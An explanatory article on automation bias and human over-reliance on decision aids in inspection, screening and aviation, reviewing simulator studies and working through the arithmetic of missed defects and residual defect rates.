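# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI decision support in inspection and audit

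## What inspection aids do and how people over-rely on them

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists named it while studying pilots, and researchers have since looked for it in breast screening, baggage X-ray, materials testing, audit and code review. In all these fields, software now points people to possible faults. This often improves results, but the software misses some faults, and a person who has come to expect it to flag every one may miss them too.

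Liquid penetrant testing is a common way of finding surface cracks in metal parts. A technician coats each part with a dye that seeps into any opening in the surface, wipes off the excess and applies a developer that draws the trapped dye back out, so that a crack shows up as a bright line. Suppose that a camera then photographs a tray of six parts, and software draws a box around every line it classes as a crack. It boxes lines on two parts, one with a real crack and one with only a smear of leftover dye. A third part has a short, faint crack beside a bolt hole, which the software doesn't box. The inspector who signs for the tray studies the two boxed parts, glances over the other four and passes those four, including the one with the faint crack.

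The tray is invented, but the difficulty is real. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), See, Drury and colleagues cite detection rates of around 50% for penetrant testing. The software is an aid, meaning it marks, scores or lists items for a person who makes the final decision. Each box is a flag. The four parts without a box are unflagged items, which the aid examined but did not mark. The cracked part among them is a tool miss.

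### Search, judgement and the kinds of aid

Inspecting a part takes two difficult steps. The inspector must first search the whole surface for possible defects, then judge whether a line, for example, is a crack or a smear, and whether a crack of that size is reason to reject the part. The engineer Colin Drury combined the two steps in a single mathematical model in the 1970s. According to See and colleagues, its predictions correlated with observed hits and false alarms at above 0.8 in all but one case across 11 data sets. Search is the weaker step. At best, people make about one error in a thousand on the simplest accept-or-reject tasks, but most inspection is far more complex and typically has error rates of 20% to 30%, with misses much more common than false alarms. Drury also describes auditing as inspection applied to systems, which is a fair reason to consider the two together.

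Sound and defective parts can look alike, so an inspector needs a threshold for how suspicious a line must look before the part is rejected, though inspectors usually don't put this threshold into words. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, model this with signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of telling a signal from noise. The best threshold depends on how common defects are and how serious each kind of mistake is. An inspector should require stronger evidence to reject a part when they expect few defects, and weaker evidence when missing a crack would be disastrous.

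Aids can enter at either step, and they take several forms:

- The aid puts marks on an image. Software for mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) prompts areas that may be cancerous, and the rest of the picture stays in full view.
- Each item gets a risk score. Nothing is strictly unflagged until someone chooses a cut-off, and from then on a score just below it works like a missing mark.
- The person receives a completed defect list to confirm or correct. An overlooked defect leaves no trace on the list, so whoever checks only the entries will never come across it.
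- An auditor receives a list of exceptions, the transactions that broke some rule or looked unusual, and may never open the thousands of others.

An inspector's job depends on what the aid does. In baggage screening, See and colleagues explain, automation can take over part of the error-prone search while a person makes the final decision. When a machine both searches for defective parts and identifies them, the person mainly supervises, perhaps with a few spot checks, and lapses of vigilance may become more pronounced. This risk does not justify returning to unaided inspection. When Drury and a colleague tested an automated system on the rollers of jet-engine bearings in 1983, neither unaided people nor full automation was effective. A 1993 study found that people, sensors and computers combined typically did better than any one of them alone.

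### Counting the errors

Suppose now that the workshop runs 1,000 parts past its aid and that 50 of them are cracked.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 40 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Sound | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all parts that are defective, here 5%. Sensitivity is the share of defective parts that the aid catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound parts that it leaves unflagged, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. An analyst can draw up the same table for the inspector alone or for the inspector and the aid together, and the combined table shows how many cracked parts leave the building. The aid's ten misses are among 865 unflagged parts, and this proportion greatly affects how strongly a missing flag suggests that a part is sound.

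### Omission and commission, reliance and compliance

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose work on automation bias from 1996 onwards included NASA-funded experiments with simulated flight, distinguished two errors that people make with an imperfect aid. An omission error is failing to act on a real problem because the aid did not flag it, as when an inspector passes a part with a faint crack. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or recommendation although better evidence was available, as when an inspector scraps a sound part because the aid flagged a smear of dye that a second look would have identified.

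Commission errors can do great harm in accounting. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes what amounts to one in the British Post Office scandal. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people accepted its errors despite substantial evidence to the contrary. Omission errors can be harder to challenge because, unlike an accusation, a missed defect may give people nothing to dispute until the part breaks.

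Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, examined how people respond to alarms both when they work and when they fail. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) reports an experiment in which students used a warning indicator to help them sort signals from noise in a simulated production task. Meyer varied how valid the warning was and how close it was to the item being judged. The students partly adjusted to the indicator's validity, but they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. They found these warnings hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the information itself, as when a box is drawn on the photograph of a part. The results suggested to Meyer that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) develops the distinction.

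Compliance is acting because there is a warning. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* defines reliance as "the tendency to refrain from actions as long as no alert is issued". In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) connect these to an older pair of terms, saying that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. They add that reliance requires the person to refrain from acting because there is no warning, not merely happen to agree with its absence.

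Reading "no flag" as "acceptable" is therefore reliance in Meyer's sense. The inspector sees no box, concludes that the part is fine, and so does nothing. An inspector who examines the same part under the lamp, finds nothing and passes it has not relied on the aid, though the signature on the form looks the same. The designers may never have intended a missing flag to mean that a part is acceptable. In the breast-screening software that Alberdi and colleagues studied, prompts were meant to draw attention to an area and to have no diagnostic value, and the designers expected the tool to prevent some missed cancers without causing any.

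Some reliance is sensible, though. If an aid is reasonably accurate, a part it doesn't flag is less likely to be cracked than the average part, and Douer and Meyer show that a rational user should then require stronger evidence before rejecting that part. Reliance becomes excessive when the user gives the absence of a flag more weight than it deserves, or stops looking altogether.

Unaided inspectors also miss defects, so a defect that both the tool and the inspector miss isn't necessarily a result of automation bias. Identifying the bias requires a comparison with what the same inspectors would have found alone. Suppose the workshop's inspector, unaided, would find 80% of cracks: 32 of the 40 that the aid flags and 8 of the 10 that it misses. With the aid, the inspector finds 39 of the flagged cracks but only 5 of the others. The total rises from 40 to 44, but the inspector passes three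 cracked parts that they would have caught without help. These figures are invented, but they show how one study can correctly report that an aid improves detection while another correctly reports that it causes misses.

### Misuse, disuse and complacency

In a 1997 review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse". They call the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse", which is often caused by false alarms. They trace many false alarms to designers who ignore the base rate (prevalence) when deciding how readily an alarm should go off. In the workshop's table, 50 of 1,000 parts are cracked, and 95 of the aid's 135 flags are false. If the process improves until only 5 parts in 1,000 are cracked and the aid stays the same, it will flag 4 cracked parts and about 100 sound ones. An inspector who finds a real crack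 behind one flag in 26 will soon stop taking flags seriously.

The same inspector can disuse the flags and misuse their absence, by dismissing the boxes as smears while still assuming that a part without a box must be clean. A single score for "trust in the system" would hide this, which is a good practical reason to keep compliance and reliance separate. The terms are still in use, for example in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies them to a language model that audits code with the help of another program's findings.

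Complacency is harder to define, but its most useful definition is checking an automated system less than its actual failure rate warrants. It concerns how often and how closely a person checks, whereas automation bias concerns what the person bases a decision on. The two overlap when an inspector skips the unflagged parts. Automation bias can also occur without complacency, as when an inspector examines every part carefully, notices a faint line by a bolt hole, and passes the part because the software would have marked a real crack. Alberdi and colleagues found effects of automation bias among people reading mammograms that they could not attribute to complacency, and that could occur even when the readers said they mistrusted the tool. They also cite Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's argument that busy operators may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it, to save their attention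 for other work.

The human-factors researcher Neville Moray and his co-author Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" in 2000. In a passage reprinted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when the behaviour may be "the fault of poor systems design". Their objection has some force, because investigators use the term so loosely that it gives engineers very little to change. Aerossurance notes that when Britain's rail accident investigators classified incidents among track workers back to 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of them.

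Tying complacency to the actual failure rate meets part of Moray's objection, because anyone who uses the word must first find out how often the tool fails and how much checking that would justify. It leaves open who caused the shortfall in checking. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers introducing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Kahn and colleagues likewise look for causes in the organisation and the system's design as well as in the user. One of their cases is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The American road-safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part, and it also found that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

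The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias in Article 14, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this recognition of human fallibility vague. Awareness also doesn't reduce an inspector's workload, which may still include 865 unflagged parts to get through before the end of the shift.

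The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them, and finds that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Its main example is an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they held favourable views of AI. This experiment concerns errors of commission, in which people accept wrong outputs. For errors of omission, in which people overlook problems that a system fails to flag, the report draws on aviation and monitoring tasks with older, non-AI automation.

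## Simulator experiments on missed events

A flight simulator can present exactly the same events to people with and without an aid, which allows the comparison needed to identify automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such a comparison, which the trade publication Aviation Today described as a first for cockpit tasks. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of the experiment.

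### Six silent events

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights alone at a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a coloured marker on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. If they didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal. The flights lasted about 67 minutes in all and included 100 events that required a response.

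Half of the students had an aid, which announced events in one corner of the screen and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters correctly told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. A student who kept watching the instruments had all the information needed to respond correctly to every event.

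The other students faced the same events without any announcements. On the six silent events, both groups had the same gauges and map, and neither had a prompt. The unaided students missed an average of 0.18 of the six events (3%), compared with 2.44 (41%) for the aided students. Because the two groups were made up of different people, nobody can say which misses the aid caused, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to anything except having the aid.

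The aided students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the instruments would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

### Better scores and more misses

The same aid improved the students' overall results. The table gives the average for each group.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
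|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Misses among the 6 events on which the aid was silent | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Skitka and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their journal article that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided group did better by five events. It gained about 11 events where the aid worked and lost about six where it didn't. Each failure cancelled out roughly the gain from four events on which the aid worked. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid failed on about one event in five. This arithmetic treats all events as equally important, which is a poor assumption where one missed crack can bring down an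 aircraft.

Without the aid, students noticed 97% of the six test events but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary ones. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. Pressing any button counted as noticing a test event, but only correct responses counted for ordinary events. Some of the aid's benefit may therefore have come from telling people which button to press, rather than from alerting them to events they would have overlooked.

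Too much trust in the aid does not fit as an explanation for the misses, because the aided students tended to underestimate its reliability. On average they believed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by nearly as much. Their average estimate implied that the aid overlooked almost one event in five, which is a good reason to keep watching the gauges, but they still missed four in ten of the events that it left out.

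Students who thought that the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka at one point reverses this result, implying that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The correlations are hard to interpret because the students estimated the aid's reliability after the flights. A student who overlooked a failure could not include it in the estimate, so making errors may have raised students' trust in the aid, and trust may also have led to errors.

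The students' errors correlated more strongly with their sense of responsibility. Those who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (0.44) and many more commission errors (0.66). A person can rely on an aid to notice things without thinking highly of it. The aided group was no better at the joystick task and rated the work as just as difficult, so the students did not appear to spend the attention they saved on something else. This counts against using Wickens and Dixon's argument about busy operators to explain their misses.

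People can weigh an aid against other evidence quite sensibly when they are shown both. In a separate study for the NASA report, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges showed the other engine failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, and on average they had no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had followed wrong instructions because they had not looked at the other instruments, rather than because they had looked and dismissed them. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since the written scenarios gave the students both readings and so did not test whether they would check the gauges themselves.

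### Airline pilots

Student participants have little at stake and no professional habits. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots instead. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. They flew a simulator that reproduced part of the job, with scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. According to Aviation Today, the simulated flights ran from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400.

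During one flight, the warning display showed a false engine fire alert. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators that would help to confirm a real fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

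Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when describing how they had reached their decisions, were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been present. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a review for the American aviation regulator, calls this "phantom memory" and attributes it to a tendency to see what one expects to see. A pilot with such a memory would sincerely report having checked the warning against other evidence. Interviews are therefore a weak way to find out whether people rely on an aid, and the same caution should apply to an inspector's memory of having looked closely at a part.

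In the 1998 study, pilots with more experience had a stronger tendency towards automation bias. The 2012 review also cites 1994 work by Victor Riley, in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems after the systems had failed. The correlation among pilots does not show that flying experience caused the bias, since older pilots may differ from younger ones in other ways. It does make it unlikely that only beginners are affected.

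All the pilots in the experiment flew with automation, so the experiment cannot show how many events they would have missed without it. The researchers varied only whether pilots expected to have to justify how they used the automation, which made no significant difference to performance. Other researchers did compare aided and unaided crews, but for commission errors. Aviation Today reports that 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

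### How experience with an aid changes checking

In these studies, the aid failed occasionally from the start. In practice, someone may use an aid for weeks before noticing an error, and may check it less and less in the meantime. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Whenever something broke, an alarm sounded and an aid named the fault. Before ordering a repair, participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds.

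The first of their two experiments involved 56 engineering students, 14 of whom worked without the aid. While the aid was right, the aided participants diagnosed almost every fault correctly and worked faster than the unaided ones, who diagnosed 91% correctly. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 aided participants accepted it. Thirteen of the 14 unaided participants identified the same fault correctly.

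The aided participants gradually looked at fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, but they continued to open about 93% of those they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort. The checks were less complete when they took more effort, with participants carrying out 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex.

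The second experiment separated the effect of trouble-free use from that of seeing the aid fail. The researchers divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22 and told them all beforehand that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. In two of the groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. Participants in every group then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many participants accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

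| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| A failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the participants who had seen a single early failure, 4.5% accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. Among the groups who worked for the longer period, those who had seen a failure also checked more thoroughly throughout, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings rather than 92.0%.

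Trouble-free use had a weaker and less consistent effect. In the group that worked longer with the aid and saw no early failure, trust ratings rose as the aid kept being right, but commission errors did not. The length of trouble-free use had no significant effect on errors, and among participants who had never seen a failure, fewer accepted the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. This contradicts the idea that each success makes people a little more careless. However, the groups were small, and none worked with the aid for more than two hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces such effects develop over months and years.

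Participants who had seen the aid fail at the start needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their original level of trust, but their checking stayed close to perfect even as their trust returned. Their trust ratings alone would have given a misleading impression of how carefully they checked the aid. The ratings from Skitka's students were misleading in the opposite direction, because the students rated the aid poorly but still relied on it.

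### Three ways of accepting a wrong answer

People can accept a wrong diagnosis for several reasons, which call for different remedies. To find the reason, Manzey and colleagues stopped the second experiment as soon as each participant had responded to the final diagnosis. They then compared the record of mouse clicks with what the participant could recall. Eleven participants had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

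Six had not opened all the readings needed to test it. This ordinary kind of incomplete check matches Skitka's account of the wrong instructions in the flight simulator.

Four participants had opened every necessary reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The flow would have been at the standard level if the aid had been right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

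One person had opened the readings, remembered that they contradicted the aid, and followed the aid anyway, but could not clearly explain why. Deliberately overruling good evidence in favour of a machine accounted for one error in 11 here, though it is perhaps what most people imagine automation bias to be.

The first experiment provides some evidence against the possibility that people form a false memory of a reading after the decision, by reconstructing what they must have seen. Of the 18 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Participants who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted the diagnosis spent no longer than usual, even though the readings contradicted it.

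An auditor who relied on logs would miss this problem, because the logs would show a complete check in all 11 of those cases. The cases also give reason for caution about Skitka's conclusion that people err because they do not look, since some people look but take in very little.

### Reliability and the detection of failures

The evidence is mixed on whether people catch fewer of an aid's failures as the aid becomes more reliable and they have less reason to look. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected far fewer of the automation's failures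 than the others did. Constant reliability can therefore lead people to stop watching an aid, even when that reliability is low.

In a 2007 study of highly reliable systems, Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people monitored less well as reliability rose. Manzey and colleagues found no significant increase in errors after a longer run of correct diagnoses. These results are not strictly contradictory, because a longer run of successes does not mean a more reliable system, and accepting a wrong diagnosis is a different error from overlooking an unannounced failure. Still, no single curve relates an aid's reliability to the share of its failures that people catch.

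Which failures people see may matter more than the percentage. In the life-support simulation, a participant who ordered the wrong repair knew at once because the warning light stayed red. An inspector who passes a cracked part because the aid did not flag it usually gets no such signal. The part leaves the building, and the aid's record appears as good as before. The protective effect of an early failure might therefore be much weaker for tool misses, which users are least likely to see. Manzey and colleagues did not test this, because in their experiments an alarm always signalled that something was wrong.

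### How far the results carry over

The use of students is the easiest objection to answer. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe parallel experiments in which students and commercial pilots made a similar pattern of errors. The 1998 pilot experiment had no unaided comparison, but a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), summarised by Manzey and colleagues, did. It gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. They made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when its information was accurate, and fewer when it was inaccurate. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Manzey and colleagues also found that wrong information did harm, but they found no such difference between their three versions of an aid, so it is uncertain whether withholding recommendations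 helps.

There is less evidence from professionals on omission errors. The clearest comparison of people with and without an aid, on events that the aid did not report, is still the study of 80 students. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka again found frequent misses. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report, whether they worked alone or in pairs, but the study had no group without the aid.

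The objection about side tasks is more serious. Skitka's students had to steer constantly, and Manzey's had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh removed the other tasks and left only monitoring, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it.

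Competing tasks alone cannot explain the missed events, because Skitka's unaided students did the same steering and missed almost nothing. The misses required both a demanding task and an aid that seemed to be monitoring the gauges. An inspector who examines one part at a time, without hurry or other duties, might therefore be much less affected than these experiments suggest. But few inspectors work like that, and the flags themselves create a competing task because every flagged part needs a decision.

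Events in the simulators were also far more frequent than the defects most inspectors will see in a well-run factory. Skitka's students had to respond about once every 40 seconds, and the aid failed silently about once every 11 minutes. This difference could distort the results in either direction. Rare events are harder to stay alert for, so people with an aid might miss even more of them, but people without an aid would miss more too. The unaided students overlooked only 3% of the test events, whereas error rates of 20% to 30% are typical of complex inspection. An aid could hardly improve on the students' performance, but it could easily make it much worse. The 38-point gap between the two groups is therefore good evidence that an aid can cause misses, but a poor estimate of how many it causes on a production line.

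A needle in a red zone is also much easier to interpret than a faint line beside a bolt hole. The students had accurate gauges and could tell from one look whether an event had occurred, so they never had a good reason to rely on the absence of an alert. An inspector may look carefully at a faint line and still be unsure what it is, and then some reliance on the absence of a flag can be reasonable.

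## What a missing flag is worth as evidence

How much an inspector can infer from a missing flag depends on how common defects are among unflagged parts. An inspector who knows the overall defect rate and how often the aid errs can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

### The residual defect rate

Suppose that the workshop puts 10,000 parts past an aid with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 1% of the parts are cracked. Of the 100 cracked parts, the aid flags 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 sound parts, it flags 495 by mistake and leaves 9,405 alone. That makes 9,415 unflagged parts, 10 of them cracked, or about 0.11%. This is the residual defect rate, the share of unflagged items that are in fact defective. With p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the general formula is:

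residual defect rate = (1 − Se)p / [(1 − Se)p + Sp(1 − p)]

The probability that an unflagged part is cracked is the share of all parts that are cracked and unflagged, divided by the share of all parts that are unflagged. The unflagged parts include both the cracked parts that the aid missed and the sound parts that it correctly did not flag.

Before the aid ran, each part had a 1 in 100 chance of being cracked. That chance falls to about 1 in 940 if the aid doesn't flag the part and rises to about 1 in 6.5 if it does, so a missing flag is evidence that the part is sound. Suppose the inspector, working alone, would find 82% of the cracks that the aid flags and 60% of those it misses. The inspector would then have to examine about eight flagged parts, or about 1,570 unflagged parts, to find one crack. It can therefore be rational to search unflagged parts less closely when time is short.

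A missing flag is less reassuring in a bad batch. If 10% of the parts are cracked, about 1.2% of the unflagged parts are cracked too, so an unflagged part from that batch is more likely to be cracked than a part picked at random from the ordinary batch.

False alarms matter much less here. If the aid's specificity falls to 80%, the residual defect rate rises only to 0.13%, while the share of flags that mark a real crack drops from 15% to 4%. At that specificity, a flag multiplies the odds of a crack by 4.5, and a missing flag divides them by eight. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue similarly in *Computer Aided Detection* that when a large proportion of prompts in breast screening are false, the absence of a prompt becomes more informative than its presence.

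### What the person and the aid find together

The number of cracked parts that leave the building also depends on what the inspector does with the flags. If s is the aid's sensitivity, h1 the person's detection rate on defects that the aid flags, and h0 the person's rate on defects that it misses, then:

joint sensitivity = s·h1 + (1 − s)·h0

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, use the same relation, written in terms of failures, to model people reading mammograms with prompting software. They first considered a simpler model in which the reader and the software search separately, and the search misses a cancer only if both overlook it. They abandoned it because nobody could be sure that the prompts didn't affect readers' work. The formula above doesn't need that assumption, because h1 and h0 include any influence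 the aid has on the person.

Suppose the aid raises the workshop inspector's h1 from 82% to 95% and lowers h0 from 60% to 30%. The fall in h0 is severe but plausible, because in one comparison mammogram readers with an aid found 33% of entirely unprompted cancers, while a similar group without it found 54%. The table shows the results for the 100 cracked parts.

| | Cracked parts | Found without the aid | Found with the aid |
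|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the aid | 90 | 73.8 | 85.5 |
| Missed by the aid | 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 100 | 79.8 | 88.5 |

With the tool, an inspector finds 88.5% of all cracks, up from about 80%, but finds only half as many of the cracks the tool misses. The tool is clearly worth having. However, an inspector who used the flags just as well and searched everything else as thoroughly as before would find 91.5% of the cracks, so the reduced search means missing three more cracked parts in every 10,000 inspected.

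Suppose the aid deteriorates and the inspector's habits stay the same. Each percentage point of sensitivity the aid loses lowers joint detection by 0.65 of a point (h1 − h0). Once the aid's sensitivity falls below about 77%, the pair finds fewer cracks than the inspector would alone. Even at that point, the residual defect rate is only about 0.24%, and an unflagged part is about a quarter as likely to be cracked as the average part. A missing flag can therefore be good evidence even when people rely on it so heavily that the aid does net harm.

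The break-even point depends on why the aid's sensitivity has fallen. The 77% figure assumes the cracks are the same as before, so the inspector alone would still find 79.8% of them. If the aid is unchanged but more of the cracks are the faint kind it tends to miss, the inspector alone would find fewer too, and the break-even point is about 70%.

Habits may not adjust either. Strigini and colleagues expect that readers could become less attentive if they noticed the software improving, but add that its misses may be too rare for readers to notice a change. At 500 parts a day, the workshop's inspector would catch about three tool misses in four working weeks with the aid at 90% sensitivity and about seven at 77%, a difference few people would detect without keeping a count.

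Even an aid that flagged every crack would raise joint detection only to 95%, because the inspector would still dismiss one in 20 flagged cracks. Raising it further would require the inspector to judge more accurately what the flags mark.

### Why the person and the aid miss the same defects

If the inspector and the aid erred independently, about 2 of the 100 cracks would escape both (20% of the 10 that the aid misses). In the example, 4 escape both, even before the aid changes the inspector's habits, because the inspector working alone misses 40% of the cracks that the aid misses. Short, faint cracks are hard for both the camera and the eye to detect. Strigini and colleagues account for this by adding a covariance term to the figure for independent errors. The term is positive when the same cases are difficult for both, and negative when each tends to succeed where the other fails.

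In breast screening, detection software often misses the same cancers that human readers miss. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without the software. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it unaided. The software correctly prompted 82% of the easy cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones.

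Shared misses also distort measurements of an aid's accuracy. If the workshop tests its software only against cracks that an inspector has already found, the four cracks that both the inspector and the software miss are not counted. The software's sensitivity then appears to be 92.5% instead of 90%, and the residual defect rate 0.06% instead of 0.11%. A fair test needs another way to establish which parts are cracked, such as cutting them open.

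Because of the overlap, a designer who improves the software's average performance may achieve very little. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic figures, in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult, and the reader and software together miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's failure rate on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The software's errors on easy cancers hardly matter because the reader misses 14% of these cancers when the software is right and 18% when it is wrong. For difficult cancers, the reader's miss rate rises from 40% to 90% when the software is wrong.

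Gaps of this kind are easy to mistake for the aid's influence. With the aid, the workshop's inspector finds 95% of flagged cracks and 30% of unflagged ones, a gap of 65 points. But there was already a gap of 22 points before the aid was introduced, because the cracks the aid misses are harder to see. Strigini and colleagues therefore suggest that the gap may be only a "coherence index", a measure of how closely the person's success matches the machine's.

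### Transfer of risk and unequal costs

In the workshop, the chance that a crack goes undetected falls with the aid from 18% to 5% for cracks of the kind it flags, and rises from 40% to 70% for the kind it misses. If the missed cracks are mostly short ones beside bolt holes, parts with bolt holes may have become more dangerous while the workshop's overall record has improved. Alberdi and colleagues describe the same possibility in medicine, where an aid might reduce the risk to the average patient but increase it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

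Such a transfer can occur without changing the average at all. The original analysis of the 180 mammograms found that the aid had no significant effect on the readers' sensitivity. When Povyakalo and colleagues divided up the readers and the cancers, they found that the aid had raised sensitivity on easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from normal cases. It had lowered sensitivity on difficult cancers by 14.5 points for the six readers who were best at this. These figures call for caution because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects lay, and six readers are very few. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 3 to 26 points. The result is still a good reason not to take "no effect on average" to mean that people ignored the aid.

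Whether a transfer of risk is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of miss does. With the aid, the workshop finds 11.7 more of the cracks that the aid flags and three fewer of the others. If missing an unflagged crack does more than about four times as much harm as missing a flagged one, the aid increases total harm, even though it raises detection to 88.5%. If the cracks the aid misses are mostly harmless, however, a raw count of defects understates its benefit.

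### When the inference fails

A missing flag is evidence only about defects that the aid can detect. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 parts have a bolt hole drilled in the wrong place, and that the software can detect only cracks. About 19 of the misdrilled parts will go unflagged, and the other will be flagged by accident. Misdrilled parts then make up 0.2% of the unflagged parts, the same share as among all the parts, and they outnumber the unflagged cracked parts by almost two to one. An inspector can correctly take a missing flag to mean that a part is probably not cracked, but not that it is acceptable, because the software didn't check for other defects.

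Any change in the aid or in what it processes can make the old figures wrong. For mammography, Strigini and colleagues list changes in the mix of cases, film characteristics, maintenance, the detection algorithm and its tuning. In the workshop, equivalent changes might be a new alloy that holds more dye, an ageing lamp or a software update.

An update can mislead users because they see false flags far more often than misses. Suppose the supplier lowers the software's sensitivity from 90% to 75%, which cuts false flags from 495 to 200. The inspector has less pointless work and may well think the software has improved. But if the inspector's habits don't change, the inspector and software together now find just under 79% of the cracks, slightly fewer than the inspector would find alone.

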